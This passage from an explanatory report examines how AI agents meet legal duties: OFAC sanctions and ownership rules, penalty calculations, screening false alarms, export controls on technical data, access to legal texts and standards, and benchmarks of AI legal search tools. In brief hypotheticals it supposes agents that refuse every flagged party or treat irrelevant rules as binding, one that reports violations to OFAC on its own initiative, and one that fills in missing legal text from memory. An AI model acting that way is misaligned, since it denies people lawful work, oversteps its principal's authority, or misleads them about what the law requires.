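The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. Steptoe's *OFAC Sanctions And Digital Assets* (2026) explains that they bind US citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, and anyone in the country. Some sanctions cover almost all dealings with a place, such as Iran, North Korea or Crimea. Others apply to people and organizations on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List. Anyone bound by these sanctions must freeze, or "block", any property of a listed person that comes into their possession, and cannot pay or trade with that person without a license.

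An agent can violate sanctions even when it refuses a deal. If a listed customer sends a deposit, an American seller must put the money in a frozen account and report it to OFAC within ten business days. An agent that canceled the order and refunded the deposit would commit a violation by handing over blocked property.

Sanctions also reach companies that are not on the list. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, which International Trade Insights (2025) summarizes, a company is blocked if listed persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. Two listed owners with 30 and 20 percent are enough. The rule applies to each company in a chain of ownership in turn. If a listed person owns half of company A, and A owns half of company B, B is blocked because A is, even though the listed person's economic share of B is 25 percent. If the listed person owns 49 percent of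 A and A owns all of B, neither company is blocked.

An agent with an accurate share register could do this arithmetic easily, but registers are often private and some are misleading. Paul, Weiss' *OFAC Issues Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* describes a March 2026 advisory about blocked people who transfer property on paper but secretly keep an interest in it. OFAC wants people to consider all the circumstances instead of the legal form. If a listed owner sold his shares to a cousin the week before the sanctions, the company might pass the numerical test and still be blocked.

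Summaries of the law can mislead an agent too. Mondaq's *Ignorance Is Not Bliss* (2026), which explains a similar rule for exports, first gives the ownership threshold correctly as 50 percent, then restates it "in simpler terms" as more than 50 percent. An agent that relied on the simpler version would wrongly clear a company in which listed persons own exactly half.

### Civil penalties and crimes

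One sanctions program's penalty rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 590.701*, allows a civil penalty against "any person who violates" the sanctions and mentions no state of mind. In September 2026 OFAC combined most of its penalty rules into one set of regulations. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Creates Unified Sanctions Penalties Regulations*, the maximum civil penalty is still $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The dollar amount dates from 2025. The White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* canceled the usual increase because a government shutdown had left no price data for October 2025.

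A sanctions crime requires willfulness, and the new regulations expressly include that requirement even though Executive Order 14294 on regulatory crimes exempts national security rules. The maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. Courts generally take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he didn't know which rule it broke. Ignorance of the law is therefore a defense to the crime, but not to the civil penalty. A firm whose agent unknowingly pays a blocked supplier faces little risk of prosecution but may still owe OFAC a large civil penalty.

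### Thirty payments of $2,000

Suppose an American design firm has its AI agent pay a foreign translation company's invoices. One person on the sanctions list owns 30 percent of the translation company and another owns 20 percent, but the company itself is not listed. The agent checks the company's name against the list, finds no match, and makes thirty payments of $2,000 each.

Under its *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), OFAC can close the case, send a cautionary letter or issue a formal finding of violation instead of fining the firm. If it imposes a fine, the starting amount depends on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the firm disclosed the violations voluntarily. The matrix in Federal Register (2025) gives the following amounts if OFAC counts each payment as one violation.

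| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntarily disclosed | Half the payment: $1,000 each, $30,000 in total | Half the legal maximum: $188,850 each, $5,665,500 in total |
| Not voluntarily disclosed | Schedule amount: $10,000 each, $300,000 in total | Legal maximum: $377,700 each, $11,331,000 in total |

The firm paid the translators a total of $60,000, so its penalty could start at anything from half that sum to about 189 times that sum. The schedule amount is a fixed figure for each range of transaction values. *OFAC RPPR 31 CFR Appendix A to Part 501* still sets it at $10,000 for a payment of at least $1,000 but less than $10,000.

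Because OFAC calculates penalties per violation, splitting a sum into many payments raises the total. If the firm had paid the $60,000 at once, the schedule amount would have been $100,000 instead of $300,000. The difference is much greater for agents that buy data or computing time in tiny amounts, because the schedule amount for any payment under $1,000 is $1,000. An agent that paid a blocked data provider one cent per request would have spent $100 after 10,000 requests, and the schedule amounts would total $10 million. OFAC would probably not demand that much, since its guidelines call for a proportionate response, but the firm would have to rely on OFAC's restraint.

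OFAC also generally reduces the starting amount by 25 to 40 percent for a firm that cooperates substantially but made no voluntary disclosure, which would bring $300,000 down to between $180,000 and $225,000. It can grant a further reduction of up to 25 percent for a first violation in five years, and it treats a group of similar violations in one notice as a single violation for this purpose.

OFAC decides whether a case is egregious mostly by looking at willfulness, recklessness and awareness of the conduct. For a company, it considers what managers knew and what they had reason to know from "all readily available information". Suppose that before the fifth payment the agent downloaded a registry extract naming both owners, but no person read it. The extract was available to the managers, and OFAC might call it a warning sign that the firm ignored. If that made the whole case egregious,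 the starting amount for undisclosed violations would rise from $300,000 to more than $11 million.

A principal can avoid liability for crimes that require knowledge by not checking, but here the firm is liable for all thirty payments even if the agent never downloads the extract. OFAC also considers whether a company designed a process to avoid knowing. It is therefore sensible to design the agent to check the extract and stop paying if it finds a problem.

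Companies have asked OFAC to promise not to hold them responsible for "rogue employees" if they have a reasonable compliance program. OFAC refused and said it would decide each case on its facts. It would probably say the same about an AI agent that ignored its instructions. When OFAC chooses a penalty, it does count a good compliance program in the firm's favor, along with a low number of violations relative to the firm's total transactions.

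### Who has to disclose, and when

Voluntary disclosure would save the design firm $270,000 if the case is not egregious, but the firm could easily lose that saving. If a bank blocks or rejects the thirty-first payment and reports it as the law requires, OFAC will not treat the firm's disclosure of the first thirty as voluntary, even if the firm reported them first. The rule applies if the bank reports any "substantially similar" violation, including another in the same series.

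The agent could also cost its principal the discount by reporting the violations itself. OFAC doesn't count a disclosure toward the discount if someone inside a company makes it without senior management's authorization. That rule was written with human whistleblowers in mind, but if an agent emailed OFAC on its own initiative, its principal would probably face the higher penalty too. It would be better to design the agent to check past payees whenever the list or the ownership data changes, stop further payments to any that are now blocked, and tell a manager at once.

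### Screening a million counterparties

Most companies screen for blocked parties by comparing names with the list. Suppose an agent screens one million counterparties, of whom 100 are blocked. It flags 99 percent of the blocked ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others (its false-positive rate).

- True alerts: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alerts: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are correct: 99 ÷ 10,098, or about 1 percent

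Blocked parties are so rare that even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Reviewing all 10,098 alerts at ten minutes each would take a person 1,683 hours, or about 42 working weeks. An agent that refused every flagged party would turn away 9,999 legitimate customers and suppliers to avoid 99 blocked ones. One that refused only when the chance of illegality reached 5 percent would approve every flagged party and pay all 99 blocked ones, because each flagged party has only about a 1 percent chance of being blocked.

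A second check would help a great deal if it used different evidence, such as birth dates, addresses or registration numbers, but repeating the same name comparison would not help. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about 98 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain, so roughly half would be correct. It would also wrongly clear about one blocked party, in addition to the one that the first check missed.

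Small differences in spelling can cause screening software to miss a match. In 2019 Apple agreed to pay $466,912 in a case about a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o. Apple's software had failed to match that name on the sanctions list with "SIS DOO" in Apple's records. A language model would probably recognize the two as the same, but it might also produce more false alerts by matching unrelated names.

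The ownership rule creates a larger gap. Suppose the million counterparties also include 100 unlisted companies half-owned by blocked persons. A name check would flag about one of them, by accident. The agent would find about 100 of the 200 blocked parties, so its real sensitivity would be 50 percent, even though it scored 99 percent when tested against the list.

Some payees hide who will benefit from the money. Legal 500's *When Sanctions Evasion Becomes An AML Problem* (2026) describes a familiar supplier that asks an American buyer to pay an unfamiliar company abroad. The goods and price are unchanged, and screening finds no match. On October 1, 2026, the Treasury sanctioned A7, a Russia-linked network that it accuses of moving money through such arrangements. A7 gives each deal a "sub-agent" that appears on the documents as the contracting or paying party. A separate Treasury proposal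 would give banks lists of sub-agents through a secure portal, so a purchasing agent outside a bank probably couldn't search them. The agent could still notice that the payee is not the company in the contract and ask why.

Hiring carries a similar risk. Holland & Knight (2026) describe North Korean operatives who pose as job candidates to get remote technology work. They report that OFAC sanctioned six people and two entities in March 2026 for facilitating such schemes. An AI agent that hires freelance programmers could check a name that belongs to someone else and then pay one of these operatives.

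### Advice as a sanctions violation

In December 2025 Exodus, a Nebraska company that makes software for holding digital currency, agreed to pay $3,103,360 to settle apparent violations of US sanctions on Iran. Mondaq's *OFAC Settlement With Blockchain Wallet Provider Spotlights Sanctions Risks For Digital Assets* reports 254 apparent violations, in which staff gave technical or customer support to users who had said they were in Iran. OFAC treated 12 of them as egregious because staff had advised users to get around another company's controls by hiding their location with a virtual private network. Exodus's terms of use banned customers in Iran, but the company had not trained its staff on the ban or built practical ways to enforce it.

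A support chatbot could commit the same violation without any access to money. A request for help with a connection problem looks harmless unless the chatbot considers the customer's location. Telling it to obey "applicable laws" would be much like relying on Exodus's terms of use. Mondaq's *OFAC–Exodus Settlement* says OFAC expects digital currency exchanges to block users by internet address when they have that information. It also mentions a September 2025 settlement with ShapeShift, an exchange with 17,183 apparent violations, which shows how quickly violations accumulate on an automated service.

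OFAC does not appear to have brought a case over a payment made by an AI agent. Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) says that OFAC has no separate rules for AI and that existing sanctions apply to automated services as they do to human ones. For agents that hold and spend stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar), lawyers at Cahill (2026) expect enforcement to focus on who authorized and controlled the system. That suggests that OFAC would pursue the business that deployed the agent, but a developer that kept control of the wallet or the payment rules could also be at risk. The Cahill lawyers add that OFAC's system assumes a human is always involved, whereas users can now set an agent's limits in advance and leave it to pay.

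### Answering an engineering question

Export controls apply to information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly controls civilian items with military uses, along with the "technology" needed to develop, produce or use them. The State Department controls weapons and other defense articles, along with "technical data" such as the information needed to design, make or repair them.

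Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a drawing can be enough. The Commerce Department goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department considers every citizenship the person has held. Permanent residents of the United States, refugees and people with asylum don't count as foreign nationals under these rules.

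Export controls exempt published information. Under Commerce's rules, technology is published if the public can get it and is free to pass it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. State's list of ways to publish is somewhat narrower. State also exempts general engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

Suppose an engineer at an American jet engine company asks the company's AI agent how to cast a turbine blade as a single crystal. The agent can explain to anyone, from textbooks, why such blades resist heat. But the company's files also contain its unpublished mold temperatures and cooling rates, and the Commerce Department requires a license to share this kind of technology with citizens of almost any other country. If the engineer is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the agent must leave those figures out unless the company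 has a license. If she is an American citizen or has a green card, the agent can include them, at least while she is in the United States.

An AI agent cannot work out an employee's citizenship or immigration status from her name or accent. A company also cannot simply keep foreign-born staff away from the agent, because federal law limits discrimination by citizenship and national origin. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a civil penalty after the Justice Department found that GM's export checks had discriminated against non-citizen workers. A company would do better to record who may see which files and have the agent follow those permissions.

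Permissions are less useful when the agent combines sources. It might draw on ten published papers and the company's files, and recommend a temperature that appears in none of the papers. The recommendation may reveal controlled technology even though most of the answer is public. A model could also work out a useful process from public sources alone, and it is unclear whether the exemption for published information covers a result that nobody has published. Search can help in simpler cases, if the agent finds a publication instead of assuming that anything it remembers is public.

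Where the model runs also matters, because sending the casting file to a server abroad could be an export even before the agent answers. The Commerce Department exempts data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, but that exemption is little help if the model has to read the file.

Civil export violations do not generally require knowledge, and Commerce's maximum penalty is close to OFAC's. Criminal violations again require willfulness. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison for violations that included sharing data from an Air Force drone project with Chinese and Iranian graduate students. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the government's list of military items.

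Whether a seller needs a license can also depend on what it knows. A pump that normally needs no license may require one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it to make chemical weapons. The Commerce Department's definition of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's willful avoidance of the facts. An agent that reads every customer message is likely to come across such facts, and a company that told it to ignore them would appear to be avoiding knowledge.

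### The affiliates rule

In September 2025 Commerce adopted its own version of the 50 percent rule. BIS (2025) says it extends restrictions to any entity that is at least 50 percent owned by companies on the Entity List, Commerce's main list of restricted foreign parties. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* adds that it covers companies owned by certain military users and by only some of the persons OFAC has blocked. American subsidiaries are exempt. When the rule is in force, a clean result from the government's combined screening list will no longer be enough to show that a foreign buyer is unrestricted.

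National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) explains that, under the rule, an exporter who knows a buyer may have a listed owner must find out how much that owner holds, and may have to seek a license if it cannot. An agent that finds a listed shareholder but not the size of its stake therefore cannot assume the stake is zero. An exporter that never learns of the shareholder would still commit a violation by selling to a covered buyer without the required license.

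The rule is not currently in force. Commerce suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and on November 9, 2026 extended the suspension to match a two-month extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) says the suspension lasts through January 10, 2027, while the National Law Review says the rule takes effect that day. Because the two sources disagree about whether a shipment on January 10 could be unlawful under the rule, an agent would need to check the official notice and any later extension.

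## Whether the texts of the law are open to the public

An agent can check the date of the affiliates rule because the Commerce Department publishes its notices in the Federal Register, which anyone may read and copy for free. Many other binding texts are harder to get. A city's fence ordinance may be online only on a private company's website, and the minimum thickness of a steel pipe may appear only in a document that a private organization sells. An agent can use a legal text if it meets four conditions:

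- The text exists in writing. Nearly all regulations do, although officials' habits in applying them often don't.
- The agent may lawfully read and copy it. Both matter, because a computer has to copy a page to process it.
- A machine can parse it. A person can read a blurred scan of a table that software would misread.
- It is current, meaning that it is the version in force on the day of the act. This is not always the newest version.

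The table shows how four kinds of American legal text compare.

| | Written | Open to read and copy | Machine-readable | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulations | Yes | Yes, except for privately owned standards they cite | Yes | Usually within days |
| State codes | Yes | Yes for the law itself | Varies by state | Often behind new legislation |
| City codes | Yes | Usually, but website terms may restrict automated copying | Varies by publisher | Often weeks or months behind |
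| Technical standards | Yes | Often only for a fee or on a read-only page | Often not | The newest edition may not be the binding one |

Federal regulations come closest to meeting all four conditions. The federal government has no copyright in its own works, and it offers the Code of Federal Regulations in a structured format that software can download in bulk. It updates the online edition on most working days, while the official annual edition can be many months old. An agent should use the online edition and check the Federal Register for changes that take effect later.

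State codes are less uniform, partly because some states have private companies prepare them. Georgia hired LexisNexis, a legal publisher, to write notes for its official code, including summaries of court decisions. The state held the copyright in the notes, and LexisNexis got the exclusive right to sell the annotated code in return for putting the statutes, without the notes, online for free. Georgia sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that publishes legal materials, for posting the whole annotated code.

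In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Georgia could not copyright the annotations in its official code. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that nobody can hold copyright in what judges and legislators produce as part of their official duties, whether or not it is binding. This rule covered the annotations because LexisNexis had written them for an arm of the legislature. Roberts worried that readers of the free "economy-class" version would see statutes without learning that courts had struck them down. An AI agent that read only the statutes would also miss those rulings. The decision doesn't require any state to publish its code promptly or in a format that software can use.

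### City codes and their private publishers

Many American cities pay a private company to arrange their ordinances into a code and put it online. The larger companies include American Legal Publishing, CivicPlus (which runs Municode), and General Code (which belongs to the organization that writes the country's main model building code).

City councils are legislatures, so under the Georgia ruling nobody should be able to hold copyright in the text of an ordinance. A publisher can still try to restrict access by contract. Website terms commonly forbid automated copying, but they vary by company and change over time, so an agent would have to read them before copying a city's code.

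It is unclear how far such terms bind a visitor to a public page. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had collected public profiles from LinkedIn, a networking site. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this probably did not violate the federal computer crime statute, but a trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. An agent that opens one section of a city code to answer one question runs much less risk than a developer that downloads every city's code. The developer could avoid the problem by getting a license from the publisher or by getting the ordinances directly from the cities.

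City codes are also often out of date, because councils pass ordinances throughout the year and publishers usually add them in batches. Suppose a council lowers the maximum height of front fences from five feet to four, starting on April 1, and the publisher's next batch appears in July. An agent that relied on the online code in May could order a fence that is a foot too tall. Publishers often state the last ordinance they included, and some list newer ones separately. The agent could compare that information with the council's minutes and ask the city clerk about any gap. An agent for a business that operates in 200 cities would have to check each city separately, because no equivalent of the Federal Register collects new ordinances from every city.

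### A steel pipe in Philadelphia

Legislators and agencies often make an outside document binding by citing it without reproducing its text, a practice lawyers call incorporation by reference. Judge Restrepo's opinion in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026) gives an example from Philadelphia in which a builder needs three documents to find one rule.

The city's building code adopts the 2018 International Building Code, a model code that a private organization, the International Code Council, wrote and owns. Section 1810.3.2.3 of the model code requires steel pipe piles, which builders drive into the ground to support a structure, to meet the material requirements of the standard ASTM A252. That standard belongs to ASTM International, a nonprofit that develops and sells technical standards.

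A252 allows the wall of a pipe to be at most 12.5 percent thinner than its nominal thickness. For a nominal half-inch wall, the minimum is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.4375 inches

A builder who used pipe with a 0.43-inch wall would break the city's code, but he may have to buy the standard it cites to find this out. The standard also has a table for finding the minimum at various thicknesses, but ASTM puts it in an appendix and labels it non-mandatory. An agent with only the mandatory text would have to do the calculation itself.

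An agent that buys the newest edition of a standard and reads it correctly could still apply the wrong rule, because the law may refer to an older edition. ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards in the UpCodes case since the 2018 building code adopted them, but Philadelphia's code still refers to the older versions. Some ASTM subscriptions include only active standards, so paying for access may not give an agent the version it needs.

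Federal agencies also use incorporation by reference. A commonly cited figure from the early 2010s, based on a government database, is about 9,500 incorporations in the Code of Federal Regulations, but this counts citations, so one standard can appear several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law and the Pro Codes Act* (2025) explains that federal rules require these documents to be "reasonably available to interested parties". In 2014 the Office of the Federal Register declined to define this as free of charge. It keeps copies for inspection in person, but this does little to help software read them. States and cities have their own policies.

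### Whether anyone can own a standard that has become law

Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns on his noncommercial website. The towns had adopted a private organization's model code, and the organization told him to take it down. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sided with Veeck over the dissent of six judges. It held that a model code enters the public domain when it becomes law. The court reasoned that nobody can own the law, and that copyright doesn't protect the wording of an enacted code because that wording is a fact that can't be expressed in another way.

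Two other appeals courts had already taken a different view. The Second Circuit upheld the copyright in a guide to used-car prices that states used to set minimum insurance payouts. It warned that ending copyright in such a work might amount to taking private property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. The Ninth Circuit upheld the American Medical Association's copyright in the billing codes that federal health programs required, and noted that nobody seemed to have trouble getting them. The judges in *Veeck* rejected the property argument because the organization had urged towns to adopt its code.

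The Georgia case did not resolve this disagreement. Public-access groups quote its statement that "no one can own the law". Standards organizations point out that its rule depends on who wrote the text, and that legislators did not write the standards. According to the Congressional Research Service, every later court to reach the question by August 2025 agreed with the standards organizations on this point.

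Those organizations have still lost most of the recent cases because courts have relied on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on Public.Resource.Org's posting of standards from ASTM and other organizations. It held that noncommercial posting of standards as incorporated into law is fair use. The decision covered 184 of the 217 standards in dispute.

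UpCodes, the defendant in the Philadelphia case, is a for-profit company. Its building codes and the standards they incorporate are free to read and copy for anyone with an account, and subscribers pay for extras such as bookmarks and AI tools. ASTM asked for an order requiring UpCodes to remove ten standards while the lawsuit continued. The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, refused in April 2026 because it found that UpCodes was likely to win.

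Restrepo reasoned that the two organizations publish the same words for different purposes. ASTM publishes current best practice, while UpCodes publishes only what the law requires, including superseded editions and local amendments. UpCodes also had to copy the standards in full, because a builder would need all of A252 to know how to comply with it.

In *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, the Copyright Alliance argues that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with its actual use of the text. This criticism is not quite fair, since the court relied on what UpCodes does, such as keeping old editions online. But builders who consult ASTM's or UpCodes's website mostly want to comply with the code, so the two purposes overlap more than the court's distinction suggests.

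The ruling is also preliminary. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc.* (2026) notes that the court lacked enough information about market harm. In 2024 a federal court in California refused to decide a similar case in UpCodes's favor without a trial, and the parties settled.

These cases give the developer of an AI agent only limited protection. Restrepo gave weight to the fact that users could read the standards for free. A developer that copied them into a private database and charged for answers could not make that argument. The law firm Reed Smith, in *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*, says the decision is "not a green light for AI training". An agent that reads A252 to check one order of pipe is more plausibly finding out what the law is than a company that trains a general-purpose model on thousands of standards.

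### Standards in European Union law

European courts have mainly considered whether people may see the standards. Harmonized standards are technical documents that European standards organizations write at the request of the European Commission. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonized standards on toys, and the Commission refused.

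On March 5, 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled for the two groups, holding that harmonized standards form part of EU law and should be freely accessible (Kanevskaia, *Is it really all about the money?*). The groups' lawyers said that this would require "a full reset" of the European system (Euronews, *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding*, 2024). The standards organizations replied that their copyright still applied and could limit what recipients did with the documents. In December 2024, two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, sued the Commission over disclosure of their standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

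The Court of Justice went further in April 2026, when it ruled on a Dutch anti-smoking foundation's challenge to the official tests for tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarettes. EU law requires laboratories to use ISO methods for these tests, but the EU had not published the methods in its official journal. Baldari (2026) reports that, under the ruling, access to the methods must be free, effective and non-discriminatory, so that anyone with an interest can check whether cigarettes comply. In *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, Clarke-Williams (2026) reports that this applies even to standards protected by intellectual property, and that the EU is responsible for the cost.

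CEN and CENELEC (2026), two European standards organizations, welcomed the judgment and stressed that the court had again not ruled on copyright. Europeans therefore have a stronger right than Americans to see these documents, but it is less clear that an agent's developer may store and reuse them.

### Who pays for the standards

Standards organizations argue that free access would remove the income that pays for their work. ASTM gets about 70 percent of its revenue from selling standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates standards work in the United States, says that such revenue pays for developing and maintaining standards. It warned that recent rulings raise serious concerns about whether the system can last (ANSI 2026). Governments also benefit from the system because they get expert technical rules without paying to write them.

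The 70 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers all of ASTM's standards, and the Third Circuit had no figure for the share that comes from standards incorporated into law. Sales of the individual standards in the case also fell significantly after ASTM updated them, which suggests most buyers want the latest edition rather than the one in the building code. The D.C. Circuit likewise found the evidence of lost sales inconclusive.

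If the losses did prove large, governments could pay a royalty when they adopt a standard. The Congressional Research Service describes this option, and a federal judge in Missouri has suggested it. Taxpayers would bear the cost, but this is fairer than charging people to read rules that bind them, since governments save money by using the standards.

Under the Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, standards would keep their copyright after becoming law as long as their owners displayed the incorporated parts online for free. The House version failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in July 2024, and members reintroduced it in 2025. IPWatchdog's *As 'Pro Codes Act' is Reintroduced, Opponents Warn of Threats to Standards* (2026) reports that four senators reintroduced the Senate version on March 19, 2026. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

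*US House bill on code standard copyrights divides industry* (Robertson, 2026) describes a House subcommittee's April 21, 2026 hearing on the bill as contentious. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers opposed the bill, saying it would force nonprofits to give away their work. Its general counsel, Delli Venneri, testified that the bill would favor some organizations' business models over others. Public-access groups also oppose the bill, but because they say it would let copyright owners control how people read the law.

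The bill would help a person with a browser more than it would help an agent. Owners would not have to allow downloading or printing, and could require users to create an account and accept terms of service. The bill would not stop owners from banning automated access. However, it leaves fair use unchanged, so services such as UpCodes could still rely on it.

### When a binding text is closed to the agent

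Not having the text of a law rarely excuses the principal. The man in *Lim Chin Aik* escaped conviction because nobody had published the order against him, but anyone can buy a copy of A252. A builder who said that his agent had not bought the standard would probably also fail to establish Canada's defense of reasonable care, because the price is a small part of the cost of a building.

The agent should first look for a lawful free copy. The National Fire Protection Association, for example, offers its standards on a read-only website. If the site's terms forbid automated access, the agent can tell its principal which section to read. ASTM says it will give a standard to anyone who cannot afford it, but Restrepo called the process opaque and found no evidence that anyone had used it for the ten standards in the case. For a large project, the agent can ask for permission to buy the right edition.

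The agent could also ask people who already have the text. The city's building department could tell it which edition applies, and the pipe supplier could certify that the pipe meets that edition. A certificate would reduce the chance of a violation. If it was wrong, it would not be a defense to a strict liability offense, but it might give the builder a claim against the supplier.

The agent should not supply the missing text from memory. A252 or a summary of it may have been in the language model's training data, but the model may be unable to identify the edition, and a wrong percentage would look as plausible as the right one. If the agent cannot get the text, it should name the missing document and say which decision depends on it, instead of reporting that the pipe "appears compliant". For small jobs, the standard may cost more than the work is worth. A homeowner who wants one electrical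 outlet replaced would do better to have the agent hire a licensed electrician, who needs to know the code anyway.

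## How accurately AI finds the rules that apply

An agent that may lawfully read every legal text still has to find the few that apply to its task. It can miss a rule, misread one, or cite one that doesn't exist. With the guitar from Lisbon, it might miss that mother-of-pearl inlay can need its own declaration. It might find the CITES exemption for finished instruments and wrongly apply it to Brazilian rosewood. Or it might report a permit requirement under a section number it made up.

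A test score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks the test measures. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) points out that LegalBench, a set of 162 legal reasoning tasks, supplies the relevant rule in the prompt. A high score on LegalBench therefore shows that a model can read a rule, but doesn't show whether it could have found the rule itself.

Researchers measure a search for applicable rules by its recall, the share of applicable rules it finds, and its precision, the share of its findings that apply. An agent checking its own conduct needs to find every applicable prohibition, because obeying the others is no defense to breaking one. A lawyer who needs one good precedent, by contrast, can stop searching when she has it. The agent is also more likely to correct a false alarm than a miss, because it can reread an irrelevant provision and discard it, but nothing prompts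 it to look again for a rule it never found. Low precision is still a problem, because an agent that treated irrelevant provisions as binding would refuse lawful work.

### LaborBench

LaborBench tests AI systems on unemployment insurance, which every US state runs under its own statutes. Each year attorneys at the Department of Labor spend about six months comparing these laws and publish the results in 200 pages of tables. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) converts these tables into the benchmark's questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from federal law.

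In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions. Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI are commercial products that advertise surveys of the law in all fifty states. STARA, the Statutory Research Assistant, is a research system from Stanford. The table also includes the best earlier result from standard retrieval, in which a search engine finds a few passages and a language model answers from them.

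| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Standard retrieval | 66% | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| STARA | 83% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| STARA, corrected | 92% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Westlaw AI had higher recall than STARA, but half of its yes answers were wrong. On a question about which states may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, it named 21 states that were not in the department's tables, and only one of them was correct. For some of the others, it mistook laws on deducting child support for laws on food stamps. Lexis+ AI missed about seven in ten of the provisions it should have found, so an agent that relied on it would overlook most of the rules.

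STARA's figures needed correcting because the department's attorneys had made mistakes too. When the researchers checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes, they found that 135 were real provisions missing from the tables. For example, the tables listed ten states that allow people to collect benefits while starting a business, and STARA found five more. Another 44 were errors in its reasoning, many involving expired provisions still printed in the code. In the other two, STARA cited the wrong state's law.

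STARA's makers helped write this comparison, and they corrected only STARA's score. In a sample of three questions, 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were also correct, so both tools' precision should be somewhat higher. But correcting their scores might lower their recall, because they missed some of the provisions that the attorneys had missed. The uncorrected scores are therefore the fairest to compare.

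The test conditions also hurt the commercial tools. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the background from each question. The main test asked Lexis+ AI about all fifty states at once. When the researchers asked about three states at a time instead, it changed 12 of 24 answers, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent.

Some of the comparison figures are unreliable. Standard retrieval's accuracy is 70 percent in the paper's abstract but 66 percent in its main table. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) for answering yes every time is 73 percent in the text but 67 percent in the table. Neither F1 score fits the error counts well. Westlaw AI's 596 false positives imply that only about 40 percent of the original correct answers were yes, so answering no every time would have been about 60 percent accurate, slightly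 better than Westlaw AI. These discrepancies don't affect STARA's lead, but they make it hard to tell how much the commercial tools improve on guessing.

STARA searched only statutes, which is a more serious limit for regulatory offenses. It missed rules on part-time job searches that Utah, Oregon and Nevada keep in regulations or policy documents. Each LaborBench question also names the rule to look for, but an agent buying a guitar would have to work out for itself that rules on mother-of-pearl might apply.

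### STARA and the list of federal crimes

Ordinary search works poorly on statutes because a provision may be a fragment of a sentence that depends on definitions many pages away. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, in *What Is the Law?*, describe how STARA handles this:

1. It splits a legal code into its smallest numbered units, then groups or divides them into passages of about 1,000 words.
2. It adds the headings above each passage, the definitions of its terms, and any opening or closing words that belong to the same sentence.
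3. A broad keyword filter reduces the code to a few thousand candidates. Users can skip this step if they are willing to pay for a full search.
4. A language model compares every remaining passage with the user's criteria, decides whether it matches, and gives reasons.

Most AI research tools instead gather some relevant documents and summarize them, which works badly when the task is to list everything. Surani and colleagues asked several systems for every federal criminal statute. STARA found 1,983 provisions, Google's Gemini Deep Research 282, Westlaw AI 113 and OpenAI Deep Research 84. The researchers ran this comparison around early 2025, so newer versions of the other tools may do better.

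STARA's list has 514 more provisions than the 1,469 that Canaparo and colleagues found by keyword search. The difference is plausible because the accuracy tests of the keyword search allowed for some 700 missed sections. But some of the additions may not be crimes. The reported precision of 98 percent comes from a sample of 50 provisions, and one error in 50 is statistically compatible with a true precision of about 89 percent. *STARA Datasets*, a web page by Stanford RegLab, which built the system, gives the number of additional provisions as "nearly 800". That figure probably comes from an earlier total of 2,305, which the researchers withdrew because it included duplicates.

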